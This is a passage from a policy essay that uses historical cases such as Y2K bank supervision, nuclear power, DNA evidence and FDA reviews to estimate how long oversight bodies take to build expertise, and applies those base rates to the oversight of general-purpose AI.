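The Federal Reserve met that date. It had examined all 1,618 of its institutions and rated 96% of them satisfactory, as GAO reported in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998). By September 1999, 99.7% of institutions across all five agencies were rated satisfactory, according to the OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress* (1999).

They did this with few specialists. The Federal Reserve had 73 examiners who specialised in information systems, or one for every 22 institutions, and more than half of them were part-time. The agency for savings institutions had 24 for about 1,200, or one for every 50, American Banker reported. These numbers were workable because examiners checked whether each bank had listed its systems, repaired them, tested the repairs and planned for failures, rather than reading the banks' programs. Examiners without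 a computing background could do much of this checking after a short course.

The agencies also knew exactly what the defect was, and it was the same everywhere. They already had examiners with the right to enter banks, and in 1998 Congress made sure all the financial regulators could examine year 2000 work. Nobody could extend the deadline. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, called it "uncompromising" and made the problem its top priority for safety and soundness.

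Even under these conditions the agencies started late. GAO thought the Federal Reserve should have begun at least six months earlier. Under the first examination procedures, examiners checked whether a bank's work was "well underway", but the term was not defined, so different examiners could have reached different conclusions about the same bank. The Federal Reserve began special training in January 1998, months after it had started detailed examinations. Advice on contingency plans came out that May, and one regulator found small banks that had made no plans because they were waiting for it.

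A satisfactory rating meant that a bank was on schedule, not that its systems would work. The new year brought no serious computer failures, as one would expect if supervision had been good, but banks also had strong reasons of their own to fix their systems. Nobody tested whether examiners would have noticed a bank that lied about its results. The agencies also did not have to absorb a new field, because they had examined banks' computers for years and now had to check them for one known problem. The case is good evidence that supervisors can expand a familiar kind of checking in two years, but it doesn't help much in estimating how soon they could judge a technology whose faults nobody had yet identified.

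### The stage dates

For aviation, the measured period begins with Lockwood's first inspection in 1926, not the first flight. The first serious challenge was the 1931 crash, which revealed that inspectors had been passing wings whose interiors they could not see. Dedicated capacity dates from 1929, when the nine offices existed, though it is unclear whether they had enough inspectors for all the flying.

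For nuclear power, the starting point is 1956, when the Atomic Energy Commission issued its first permits for private power plants. The commission already had specialists, so dedicated capacity also dates from 1956. Common standards date from 1971, when general design rules for reactors took effect. A separate agency came much later than the specialists did, after 19 years in nuclear power and 32 in aviation, though it is not one of the five stages.

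The example from medicine concerns a single procedure, the yearly eye examination for patients with diabetes. A 1981 trial showed the value of early treatment for eye disease caused by diabetes, and the American Diabetes Association issued guidelines on eye care in 1988. Sixteen years after the trial, only 38.4% of patients were having the yearly examination. Doctors did not yet generally follow the guidelines, so the lag was longer than 16 years, but its full length is unknown. It reflects what doctors did, not how well they could judge the research.

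The auditing case starts in 1954, when the period covered by Singleton and Flesher begins and American companies were first putting business records on computers. The date for dedicated capacity is rough, because the association's 9,000 members in 1986 may have been too few to count as dedicated capacity, and not all of them were auditors in the United States. The year 2000 case starts with the warning letter of 1996. The challenge came in early 1998, when GAO criticized the examination procedures, and dedicated capacity dates from that summer, by which time the Federal Reserve had finished training its examiners.

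The figures in brackets are lags in years.

| Stage | Aviation | Nuclear power | Diabetic eye care | Auditing | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | 1926 | 1956 | 1981 | 1954 | 1996 |
| 2. First serious challenge | 1931 (5) | 1972 (16) | no firm date | 1973 (19) | 1998 (2) |
| 3. Common standards | 1926 (0) | 1971 (15) | not by 1997 (at least 16) | 1974 (20) | 1997 (1) |
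| 4. Dedicated capacity | 1929 (3) | 1956 (0) | no firm date | about 1986 (32) | 1998 (2) |
| 5. Routine competence | not measured | not by 1979 (at least 23) | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Aviation has no measure of routine competence, so treating it as an unfinished case would give a lag of at least 100 years, which would reveal little about its inspectors. Nuclear power has a minimum lag because the accident at Three Mile Island exposed a specific failure to act on a known warning.

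## Why expertise builds slowly, and what has sped it up

Nuclear regulators inherited their specialists, while bank supervisors took 16 years to set up dedicated programmes for derivatives. Much of the difference is due to how many experts an oversight body can recruit, how long they stay, and how long their knowledge remains useful.

### A model of the stock of experts

Let E be the number of people in an oversight body who know enough to check current work. Each year h newly trained people join them. A share q of the experts leaves, and a further share d stays but falls out of date as the field changes. The stock then changes at the rate

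dE/dt = h − (q + d)E

and settles where losses equal arrivals, at E = h/(q + d).

Suppose a body gains 30 trained people a year and each year loses 15% of its experts to other jobs and retirement, and another 10% because their knowledge goes out of date. The number of experts levels off at 120 (30/0.25). If the body starts with none, it has 76 experts, or 63% of that number, after four years (1/0.25), and 104 after eight. If recruits need two years of training first, it reaches each of these levels two years later.

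If the field moves faster and d rises to 0.50, the number of experts with current knowledge settles at 30/0.65, or about 46. To keep 120, the body would have to bring in 78 people a year instead of 30. A staff list would not show the shortage, because it includes people whose knowledge is outdated. If they leave at the same rate as everyone else, total staff settles at 30/0.15 = 200 in both the slow and the fast field. But only about 46 of those 200 can check current work in the fast field, compared with 120 in the slow one.

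The model leaves out access and tools, though tools might let 46 people do the work of 120. It counts all experts as equal, although Eric Lander contributed as much to the DNA disputes as a good many ordinary witnesses. It also treats h as fixed, when in practice a body with few experts has few people to teach new ones.

### Training

Recruits do most of their learning before a regulator hires them. A statistician or toxicologist has spent years at university, so an agency that needs one this year has to compete for people others have already trained.

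The agency then has to teach the work itself, which takes time from the staff who do it best. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale, new reviewers learn under a mentor. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training, mentoring and professional development. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), drug reviewers averaged 19 days in fiscal 2000 and 2001, but reviewers of biologics, which include gene therapies, averaged only 12. Officials said reviewers were skipping training to meet their deadlines. An overworked agency can therefore keep up with this year's applications by cutting back on training, but its knowledge then becomes outdated, which in the model means a higher d later.

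Narrow tasks need much less preparation, as the short courses for the year 2000 checks showed.

### Pay and turnover

Regulators often lose staff to the companies they regulate. From 1998 to 2000 more than 1,000 people, about a third of the staff, left the SEC, which regulates American securities markets. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) put turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners at 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar government jobs. SEC officials said their staff often earned 50% less than people in comparable private jobs, and 18% to 39% less than staff at other federal financial regulators. In GAO's survey, 78% of former staff called pay an important reason for leaving. Poor prospects for promotion, a complaint of 57%, were partly a pay problem too, since promotion was the main way to earn more.

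The FDA's figures suggest that demand from industry also affects how quickly regulators build expertise. In fiscal 1998 to 2000, its mathematical statisticians left at a rate of 14.1% a year, compared with 7.3% across the government, and its pharmacologists at 9.6%, compared with 7.4%. Its chemists left at 5.8%, slightly less than chemists elsewhere in government. FDA officials blamed drug companies' demand for people with experience of regulatory review. This demand can make trained regulators harder to keep, because companies value the same experience that makes them useful to the public.

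Congress freed the SEC from the federal pay scales in 2002, and the commission raised salaries. When GAO surveyed the staff again, it found them happier with their pay and their jobs than three years earlier (Government Executive, *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency*, 2004). The SEC's chairman said turnover fell from 8% in fiscal 2001 to 1.5% in fiscal 2003 (Government Executive, *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult*, 2004). The 8% is not comparable with GAO's 15%, which covered only three professions. Higher pay probably explains much of the drop, though a weaker job market after 2000 may also have kept people in their posts. The SEC still struggled to hire accountants, whom private firms in Washington paid substantially more.

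In the model, with h at 30 and d at 0.10, cutting q from 8% to 1.5% raises the eventual stock from 167 experts to 261. But the gain from better retention is slow, and the first 63% of it takes almost nine years.

Agencies can lose expertise much faster. The SEC's attrition rate was 3.8% in fiscal 2020 and 6.4% in 2022, according to The Block's *Government report* (2022). In fiscal 2025 about 18% of its employees left, most of them through voluntary departure programmes that followed White House orders to shrink the federal workforce. The division that oversees investment funds lost 24%. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) adds that the commission had been under a hiring freeze since the start of fiscal 2024. Of 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said that departing colleagues took unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. The sample wasn't representative, but the complaint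 is plausible. In the model, a body that starts with 120 experts, loses 18% a year on top of the usual 10% to outdated knowledge, and hires nobody has 91 left after a year. Once normal hiring and turnover return, it needs nearly three years to regain half of what it lost.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Nobody seems to have measured d well. DNA laboratories used the band method for about 14 years before dropping it, which gives a rough estimate of 7% a year. That rate is too high for some of their knowledge, such as the product rule, which outlasted the band method. People who learn the principles of a field probably stay current longer than people who learn its equipment.

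In a survey that GAO cites, 27% of drug and biotechnology companies said FDA reviewers' lack of expertise impeded approvals, up from 17% in 1995. Companies waiting for approval are not neutral judges, and high turnover could have caused the same complaint.

Rules can go out of date, just as people's knowledge can. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many proposed thresholds for deciding which AI models to regulate would have missed the first reasoning models, which developers improved mainly through training after the initial stage. The people who wrote the thresholds had assumed that improvements in capability would keep coming from the initial stage.

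A high d also makes reducing turnover less effective. Halving turnover from 15% to 7.5% raises the stock by 43% in the slow field, from 120 to 171, but by only 13% in the fast field, from 46 to 52. An agency in a fast field gains more from retraining its staff than from persuading them to stay.

### Crises and opponents

A crisis is the most commonly proposed trigger for faster learning, and it does bring money. The collapse of many American savings institutions in the 1980s led Congress to let several bank regulators set their own pay in 1989. The SEC got the same power 13 years later. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress raised the SEC's funding by 45% in 2003. GAO told Congress that year that the commission planned to spend most of the new money on 842 posts and better computers.

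The SEC hired people more slowly than it received money. At a later count, it had filled only 42% of 782 open positions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Slow to Fill Job Openings, GAO Finds*. Accountants, whom the scandals had shown it needed, were especially scarce. Congress also doesn't always need a crisis to act. By June 2001, months before Enron collapsed, the Senate and the House had each passed a bill to free the SEC from pay limits.

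Opposing experts work faster, at least at exposing problems. Defence scientists challenged DNA evidence within three years of its first use in American courts, while the first serious challenge took 13 years in derivatives and 15 in police computer work. In those two fields, few people had both the motive and the means to contest what specialists said. This comparison is weak evidence because the three fields differ in many other ways, though the one-sided DNA hearings suggest the same conclusion.

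But opponents take their expertise with them when the case ends. A judge who hears from a geneticist for twelve weeks may rule well without the court system gaining any experts. Opponents mainly bring the first serious challenge sooner, and an institution still has to hire people and write standards afterwards.

### Access and resident examiners

Inspectors also learn from what they inspect. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, and reports that public bodies in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity built up their knowledge through continued access to companies' information. Over time, this let them write more standardised guidelines. Companies learn even more from their own systems but don't always share what they learn. The paper mentions oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who kept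 quiet about Enron.

Resident examiners take this idea furthest. The OCC keeps teams at large banks year-round, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. By 2014 the Federal Reserve had assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. These teams get to know a bank's systems and the people who run them, and they can ask how managers became comfortable with a decision instead of waiting for the quarterly report.

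There are no before-and-after numbers on how much examiners gained from being on site. Neither bank agency has published how many errors its resident teams caught compared with visiting ones. The resident programmes also did not prevent the failures of 2008. Access achieves little if examiners don't use it, as happened with the banks that lent to LTCM.

Stationing examiners at a bank also makes regulatory capture more likely, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Supervisors often respond by moving examiners to a different bank at least every five years. Expertise is lost as a result, because about a fifth of the examiners must start learning a new bank each year, on top of ordinary turnover.

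### Staff from industry

Borrowing people from industry is the quickest way to get experts who need little training, but they eventually return to their employers. If all 30 entrants a year in the model were on secondment and stayed for two years on average, q would be 0.50 and the stock would settle at 50 instead of 120, though it would get most of the way there in under two years. That trade-off is reasonable in an emergency, provided that the seconded experts teach the permanent staff before they leave.

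The evidence on whether such people favour their old or future employers is mixed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. This makes sense if toughness is a sign of competence, and it gives ambitious regulators a reason to learn the field properly. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office. Banning regulators from taking such jobs for a few years might reduce the temptation, but would also make regulatory work less attractive to the people it most needs.

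Besides the risks from money and jobs, regulators may come to see industry staff as colleagues and defer to them, or they may depend on companies for nearly all their information. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators are the most exposed, because they can't check what a company tells them. If that is right, borrowing expertise from industry is safest for the agencies that need it least, because they already have good experts of their own.

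### User fees at the FDA

The best-documented attempt to buy expertise quickly began in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund reviews of their applications. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines.

| | Near the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biologics | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| All other FDA staff | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
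| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, biologics | 15 months (1993) | 22 months (2001) |

GAO's figures, which count staff as full-time equivalents, show that a regulator can almost double a specialist workforce in eight years if somebody pays for it. Drug approval times also fell, from about 24 months in 1991 to 14 in 2002. They had already been falling, though, and would have reached 20 months if the earlier trend had continued. About six months of the ten-month drop can therefore be attributed to the fees.

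Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications that companies submitted from 1977 to 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff, and the amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. At that rate, 1,000 extra reviewers would have cut 33 months from a process that took 27, so the estimate can't apply to the whole expansion, and the first few hundred reviewers probably helped most.

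Some of the new capacity went into new duties. From 1997 the FDA also promised to meet companies during drug development, and reviewers estimated that one full meeting took 125 to 545 hours of staff time. The agency could also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of an approval. The share of standard applications it approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

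The FDA's total staff barely changed between 1992 and 2000, so losses elsewhere in the agency offset the extra drug reviewers. The law made the agency keep up its own spending on drug reviews, and Congress did not fully fund pay rises, so officials cut back other work, such as inspections of medical device makers. Most of the growth in drug oversight therefore came from moving capacity within the FDA.

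Approval times also measure only speed, and a hurried reviewer can make mistakes. GAO found that 5.34% of the drugs the FDA approved in 1997 to 2000 were withdrawn for safety reasons, up from 1.56% of those approved in the previous four years, but these rates are based on few withdrawals. The rate was almost the same over longer periods, with 6 of 193 new drugs later withdrawn from the eight years before the fees and 9 of 259 from the eight years after. The evidence on deadlines is more worrying. Research described in Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) found that withdrawals were 5.5 times more common among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications take longer and may pile up near the deadline, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, the finding is a good reason to pay for reviewers without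 also promising decisions by a set date.

### Private auditors under public supervision

A government that can't hire enough experts could instead supervise private firms that do the checking. Private auditors can pay market salaries and expand quickly. Ball proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would volunteer in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. He argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress often underfunds even popular programmes. He thinks the British and American AI safety institutes have recruited able people despite the obstacles, so he does not base his case on hiring.

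Stein and colleagues compared nine systems, which use private auditors to very different degrees. Public bodies do more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. They employ about 1,800 people for this work in aviation and about 1,200 in medical devices, and at least 70% of them are technical specialists. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless, so the public body needs fewer than 30 people.

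Stein and colleagues scale these numbers to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, its size in 2024. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 public auditors, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They conclude that a large country would need hundreds. The range is wide because, as they acknowledge, revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing an industry needs. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying a staff of 40 by more than 30, so a small change in the starting numbers would change the estimate a lot.

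The comparison shows who does the auditing in each industry, but not how many faults they find. Its most useful lesson may be that in several industries, public bodies did the checking first, learned enough to write standard procedures, and only later handed work to private auditors. A government that starts with private auditors may have nobody who can tell whether an audit was done well.

Who picks the auditor also matters. An audit firm that wants a client to rehire it has a reason to be lenient, so Stein and colleagues prefer public bodies or publicly appointed auditors for the most dangerous risks. They would leave more routine work, such as checking a developer's management procedures, to a private market under public supervision.

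### Is rulemaking the bottleneck?

Some legal scholars attribute the delay to rulemaking procedures. Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. Important rules also need an economic analysis and a White House review, and opponents can sue. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, McGarity argued that these steps had made rules so hard to issue that agencies were turning to other ways of setting policy. Scholars call this problem ossification. If these scholars are right, hiring experts would do little to shorten the delay, because rules would still take years to issue.

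The evidence for a general slowdown is weak. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the volume and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990. Their *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012) covered all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically hampered them. A 1992 study of 150 environmental rules by Kerwin and Furlong also found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

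The Cato Institute also timed 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014, from when they first appeared on the government's public agenda to when they were published in final form. The median time was 401 days. Forty rules took more than five years, and the delays were concentrated in a few agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which expects industry to fight almost everything it proposes, finished only four rules, which took a decade on average. The institute opposes making regulation easier, so the result supports its position, but the figures are easy to check.

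*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees, objects that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets for them and that people who know the agencies well consider delay a serious problem. Counts of finished rules also miss any rule that an agency never started because procedure discouraged it.

Still, agencies can move quickly when politicians want them to. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finish rules sooner when one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, and sooner still when the law sets a deadline. By the end of 2012, less than two and a half years after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, agencies had completed 26 major rules under it, following much the same procedures as other agencies.

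The typical delay is also short compared with the lags in the historical cases. Bank supervisors took 17 years to reach binding standards for derivatives risk, and saving the full 401 days would have reduced that to about 16 years.

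## From the cases to a base rate

Eight of the histories are separate enough to count as cases: DNA evidence, police computing, derivatives, aviation, nuclear power, diabetic eye care, auditing and the year 2000 problem. DNA mixtures are grouped with other DNA evidence because the same courts and laboratories dealt with both. The table gives the year of first use and the lag in years to each later stage. A plus sign marks a right-censored lag, which is longer than the number shown, and a dash means there is no firm date or no measurement.

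| Case | First use | First serious challenge | Common standards | Dedicated capacity | Routine competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA evidence | 1986 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Police computing | 1974 | 15 | – | 46+ | 52+ |
| Derivatives | 1981 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 45+ |
| Aviation | 1926 | 5 | 0 | 3 | – |
| Nuclear power | 1956 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 23+ |
| Diabetic eye care | 1981 | – | 16+ | – | – |
| Auditing | 1954 | 19 | 20 | 32 | – |
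| Year 2000 problem | 1996 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |

### The two medians

The lags to common standards in seven cases are 0, 1, 12, 15, 16+, 17 and 20 years, so the median is 15. The lag for eye care (16+) is unfinished, but it is already above the median, so its final length won't change the result. Police computing has no date for this stage, and including it would put the median between 13.5 and 16 years.

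Routine competence is much harder to summarise, because only DNA evidence has reached it. Three other cases had still not reached it after 23, 45 and 52 years. The median of the four lags is halfway between the second and third shortest, which are at least 23 and 45 years, so the median is at least 34 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the usual statistical method for censored data, gives no median, because three of the four cases had not reached routine competence when observation ended.

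The 34-year figure depends on counting police forces and bank supervisors as not yet competent, though they may be competent and nobody has measured it. A more lenient count ends each period at the last clear sign of failure, which is 1989 for police computing, 2008 for derivatives and 1979 for nuclear power. This gives a median of at least 19 years. The other four cases have no usable measure. If all four professions became competent within 14 years without anyone recording it, the median for all eight would be 14 years or less.

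| Change to the data | Median to common standards | Median to routine competence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | at least 34 |
| Drop DNA evidence | 15.5 to 16 | at least 45 |
| Drop police computing | 15 | at least 23 |
| Drop derivatives | 13.5 | at least 23 |
| Drop aviation or the year 2000 problem | 15.5 to 16 | at least 34 |
| Drop nuclear power | 14 to 14.5 | at least 45 |
| Drop eye care or auditing | 13.5 | at least 34 |
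| Start nuclear power 3 years earlier | 16 to 17 | at least 35.5 |
| Start nuclear power 3 years later | 12 | at least 32.5 |
| Start every case 3 years earlier | 18 | at least 37 |
| Start every case 3 years later | 12 | at least 31 |

The first median depends most on nuclear power, which is the middle case. Moving any other case's first-use date by three years leaves that median between 13 and 15 years. The median for routine competence is far less stable, since dropping one case can move it by 11 years.

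### The record of reference class forecasting

The argument for starting from past cases goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about the outcomes of similar cases, and found that people rely mostly on the first. This makes plans too optimistic. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or bad weather, and although each is unlikely, at least one may well happen. They recommended asking how long such projects usually take, an approach now called the outside view.

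*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, was then asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team went ahead and took eight more years. Even the expert's range is too optimistic because it leaves out the teams that never finished, just as an average is when it drops censored cases.

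Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters start with an intuitive guess about the case and move it toward the average of the class, by an amount that depends on how well such guesses have predicted outcomes. Suppose someone expects common standards for AI after 5 years, and such guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes. Using the median of 15 years as the average, the corrected forecast is 15 + 0.3 × (5 − 15) = 12 years. By Kahneman and Tversky's formula, a correlation of 0.3 would narrow the range of likely outcomes by only about 5%. They warned that they had not systematically tested their procedure, and nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts about oversight.

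Most of the later evidence comes from construction. Flyvbjerg reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement in 70 years. For the British government, he and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed road projects to work out how much to add to a new road's budget. A planner adds 15% if a 50% risk of overspending is acceptable, or 32% to reduce that risk to 20%.

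Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 large projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method became compulsory in 2003. This is a success for forecasting, but it doesn't show that anyone built more cheaply, because a bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. A project that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but only 5% over a budget of £131 million. The 38% figure for the earlier projects came from a different study, because the government had not kept the old records.

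*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and describes several comparisons in which the method beat conventional forecasts. In Iceland, where transport forecasts were already fairly accurate, one study found no clear reason to adopt it. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate. Other critics blame overruns on complexity and ordinary error instead of optimism. Even if they are right about the cause, past overruns can still help predict future ones.

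Seven lags make a much smaller reference class than 172 roads. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a reference class takes "both art and science" and that finding good data is the hardest part. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. The construction results therefore support starting from past cases, but they don't show that these seven lags will predict well.

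### Few cases, and famous ones

The most serious objection is that the best-documented cases tend to be the troubled ones. A profession that quietly learned a new field in three years would leave little for historians to find. Adding three such cases to the seven would cut the median lag before common standards from 15 years to 7.5.

A better method is to state the criteria first and then search. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, did this for US federal agencies, after noting that researchers had mostly picked earlier precedents for AI regulation by intuition. They scored agencies on five measures:

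- how many binding words, such as "shall" and "must", their regulations contain
- what share of their staff have doctorates
- how heavily they have fined large companies
- how often their regulations mention risk assessment
- how often their regulations mention the analysis of uncertainty

They dropped a sixth measure, attention to rare disasters, because experts did not agree on which terms captured it. They then averaged each agency's scores and took the top 5%, excluding agencies that do little regulating.

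The search selected 16 agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The list also includes the SEC, the OCC, the CFTC, the FDIC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Coast Guard. Anderson-Samways and colleagues did not measure any lags. They call their cut-off arbitrary and acknowledge that the wording of regulations is a poor guide to an agency's daily work.

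Four of the eight cases involve agencies on this list or their predecessors: derivatives, aviation, nuclear power and the year 2000 problem. Their lags to common standards are 17, 0, 15 and 1 years, with a median of 8. This is about half the median for all seven, so the choice of cases matters. But four is a very small sample, and two of the four involve bank supervisors. The search covered only federal agencies, so it could not have selected courts, police forces, doctors or private auditors. It also favours agencies that have many experts today, which may have been unusually quick to learn. The environmental regulator is the most obvious case to add next.

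### Hindsight and connected cases

Anyone who dates a stage decades later knows which rules lasted and which scandals mattered, and may choose dates that make a neat story. Fixed definitions help, but they leave room for judgment. For example, the date used here for common standards in derivatives is 1998, the year of the binding rule. Someone who used the OCC's 1993 circular instead would get a lag of 12 years, and the median for all seven cases would fall from 15 years to 12. The dates are in a table, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

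The cases also influenced one another. Bank supervisors who had spent the mid-1990s learning to examine derivatives then had to handle the year 2000 problem, and GAO pressed them on both. Police forces and auditors were both struggling with the spread of computers. Connected cases contain less information than independent ones. If each pair of lags had a correlation of 0.2, the average of seven would be about as reliable as the average of three independent lags (7/(1 + 6 × 0.2) = 3.2). This is a reason to put a wider range around the median, though it doesn't make the median too high or too low.

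### Faster adoption

Past lags may overestimate future ones if adoption is speeding up. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies spread faster. In the 2008 version, they add that this acceleration had been under way for two centuries, so it began long before digital technology.

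*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies, including electric cars and mobile networks, and found an average lag of 41 years. In advanced economies, the lag was 0.68% shorter for each year later a technology was invented. If absorption lags shrank at the same rate, a field first used in 2022 would have a median lag of about 10 years to common standards instead of 15, and at least 24 years to routine competence instead of at least 34.

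There is little reason to think absorption lags shrink as fast as adoption lags. An adoption lag ends when people start using a technology, which is roughly when an absorption lag begins. Faster adoption means a profession has to start learning sooner, but it doesn't help the profession learn faster. It may even make matters worse, because more people will depend on the technology before anyone can check it.

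The most dramatic figures are the least reliable. For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues found that lags in advanced economies were about 7% shorter for each later year of invention, but they had only 12 observations, all from successive generations of mobile networks. The newest, 4G, dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so the data could not show a lag of more than 14 years for it. Solar power and electric cars, invented in 1954 and 1973, had average lags of 56 and 37 years, longer than those of some technologies invented before the First World War.

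Adoption did not steadily speed up in the DNA cases either. STR typing and software for interpreting DNA mixtures both reached the courts in the 1990s. Courts had national standards for STR typing after five years, but standards for the software took 20 years.

### Whether AI belongs in the class

Some forecasting problems have no useful precedents. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when a cure for leukaemia would be found, and a sceptic could say the same of AI. It is a general-purpose technology, used in medicine, banking, policing and programming, and it keeps changing. None of the eight fields had both of these features.

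For awkward cases, they advised forecasting a different quantity. The development costs of two very different products are hard to compare, but their percentage cost overruns are easier to compare because those depend on how people plan. Similarly, DNA typing and interest rate swaps have little in common as technologies, but both required an institution to notice a problem, agree on rules and hire people. Bodies that oversee AI must do the same.

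AI can be compared with these cases even though it is general-purpose, because computers are too, and three of the eight cases are about a profession learning to check them. Auditors took 20 years to get common standards, bank supervisors took one year for the year 2000 problem, and there is no firm date for the police. This suggests that the lag for AI will also vary, and that professions may absorb a narrow use with a known type of fault, such as a program that reads X-rays, long before they absorb systems that plan and act for themselves.

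The pace of change in AI is a better reason to doubt the comparison. In the eight cases, the field usually stayed recognisable long enough for people to learn it. Where it did not, as with DNA mixtures, the lag was long. If AI changes faster, the lag would be longer than the base rate, unless AI tools can do much of the checking. We cannot tell from the cases whether they can, because none of those professions had such tools. AI is therefore similar enough to these cases for the base rate to serve as a starting estimate, but the range around it should be wide.

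### The spread of the lags

A lognormal distribution suits lags because they cannot be less than zero but can be several times the median. The logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, so a lag is as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice it. The distribution also suits lags because causes of delay tend to multiply. An agency with half the staff it needs may take twice as long over every step, and a lawsuit may double that again. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent influences tends toward a bell curve.

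Two numbers describe the distribution: the median m, and σ, the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm. The chance of reaching a stage within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where T is the lag and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The seven lags to common standards do not fit this curve well, because two are close to zero and the other five are 12 years or more. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit treats aviation's lag as some unknown time under a year. The best fit to all seven cases has a median of 7.5 years and a σ of 1.6, which gives a one in ten chance of waiting more than 61 years. Without aviation and the year 2000 problem, the median is 16 years and σ is only 0.19, which puts 80% of lags between 13 and 21 years. That range is far too precise for five cases with debatable dates. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they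 are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside them more than a quarter of the time.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the observed median of 15 years and set σ at 0.7, which is a judgment rather than an estimate from the data. About two-thirds of lags then fall between half the median and twice the median, or 7.5 to 30 years. That range covers all the alternative medians above, from 7.5 years with three quiet cases added to 18 years with every lag measured from an earlier start. One lag in ten would be shorter than 6 years and one in ten longer than 37. The curve gives a 28% chance of common standards within 10 years, close to the record of two cases in seven. It gives only a 66% chance within 20 years, although at least six of the seven cases had common standards by then, so it allows for more very slow cases than the record contains.

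For routine competence, the median lag is 34 years and σ is the same, so one lag in ten is shorter than 14 years and one in ten is longer than 83. DNA evidence, at 14 years, would be among the fastest tenth. If competence has to be demonstrated, 34 years is the lowest median consistent with the four cases. If we instead assume that police forces and bank supervisors became competent soon after their last clear failures, the median is 19 years, with one lag in ten shorter than 8 years and one in ten longer than 47.

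## How fast AI oversight capacity is growing

The professions in the earlier cases took a median of 15 years to get from first use to common standards. Oversight of general-purpose AI (models that can write, program and carry out tasks in almost any field) is about four years old if counted from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Regulators encountered narrower programs, such as those that score borrowers, long before that, so the 2022 date suits the new government bodies that test general-purpose models better than it suits bank supervisors or courts.

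### The five stages in late 2026

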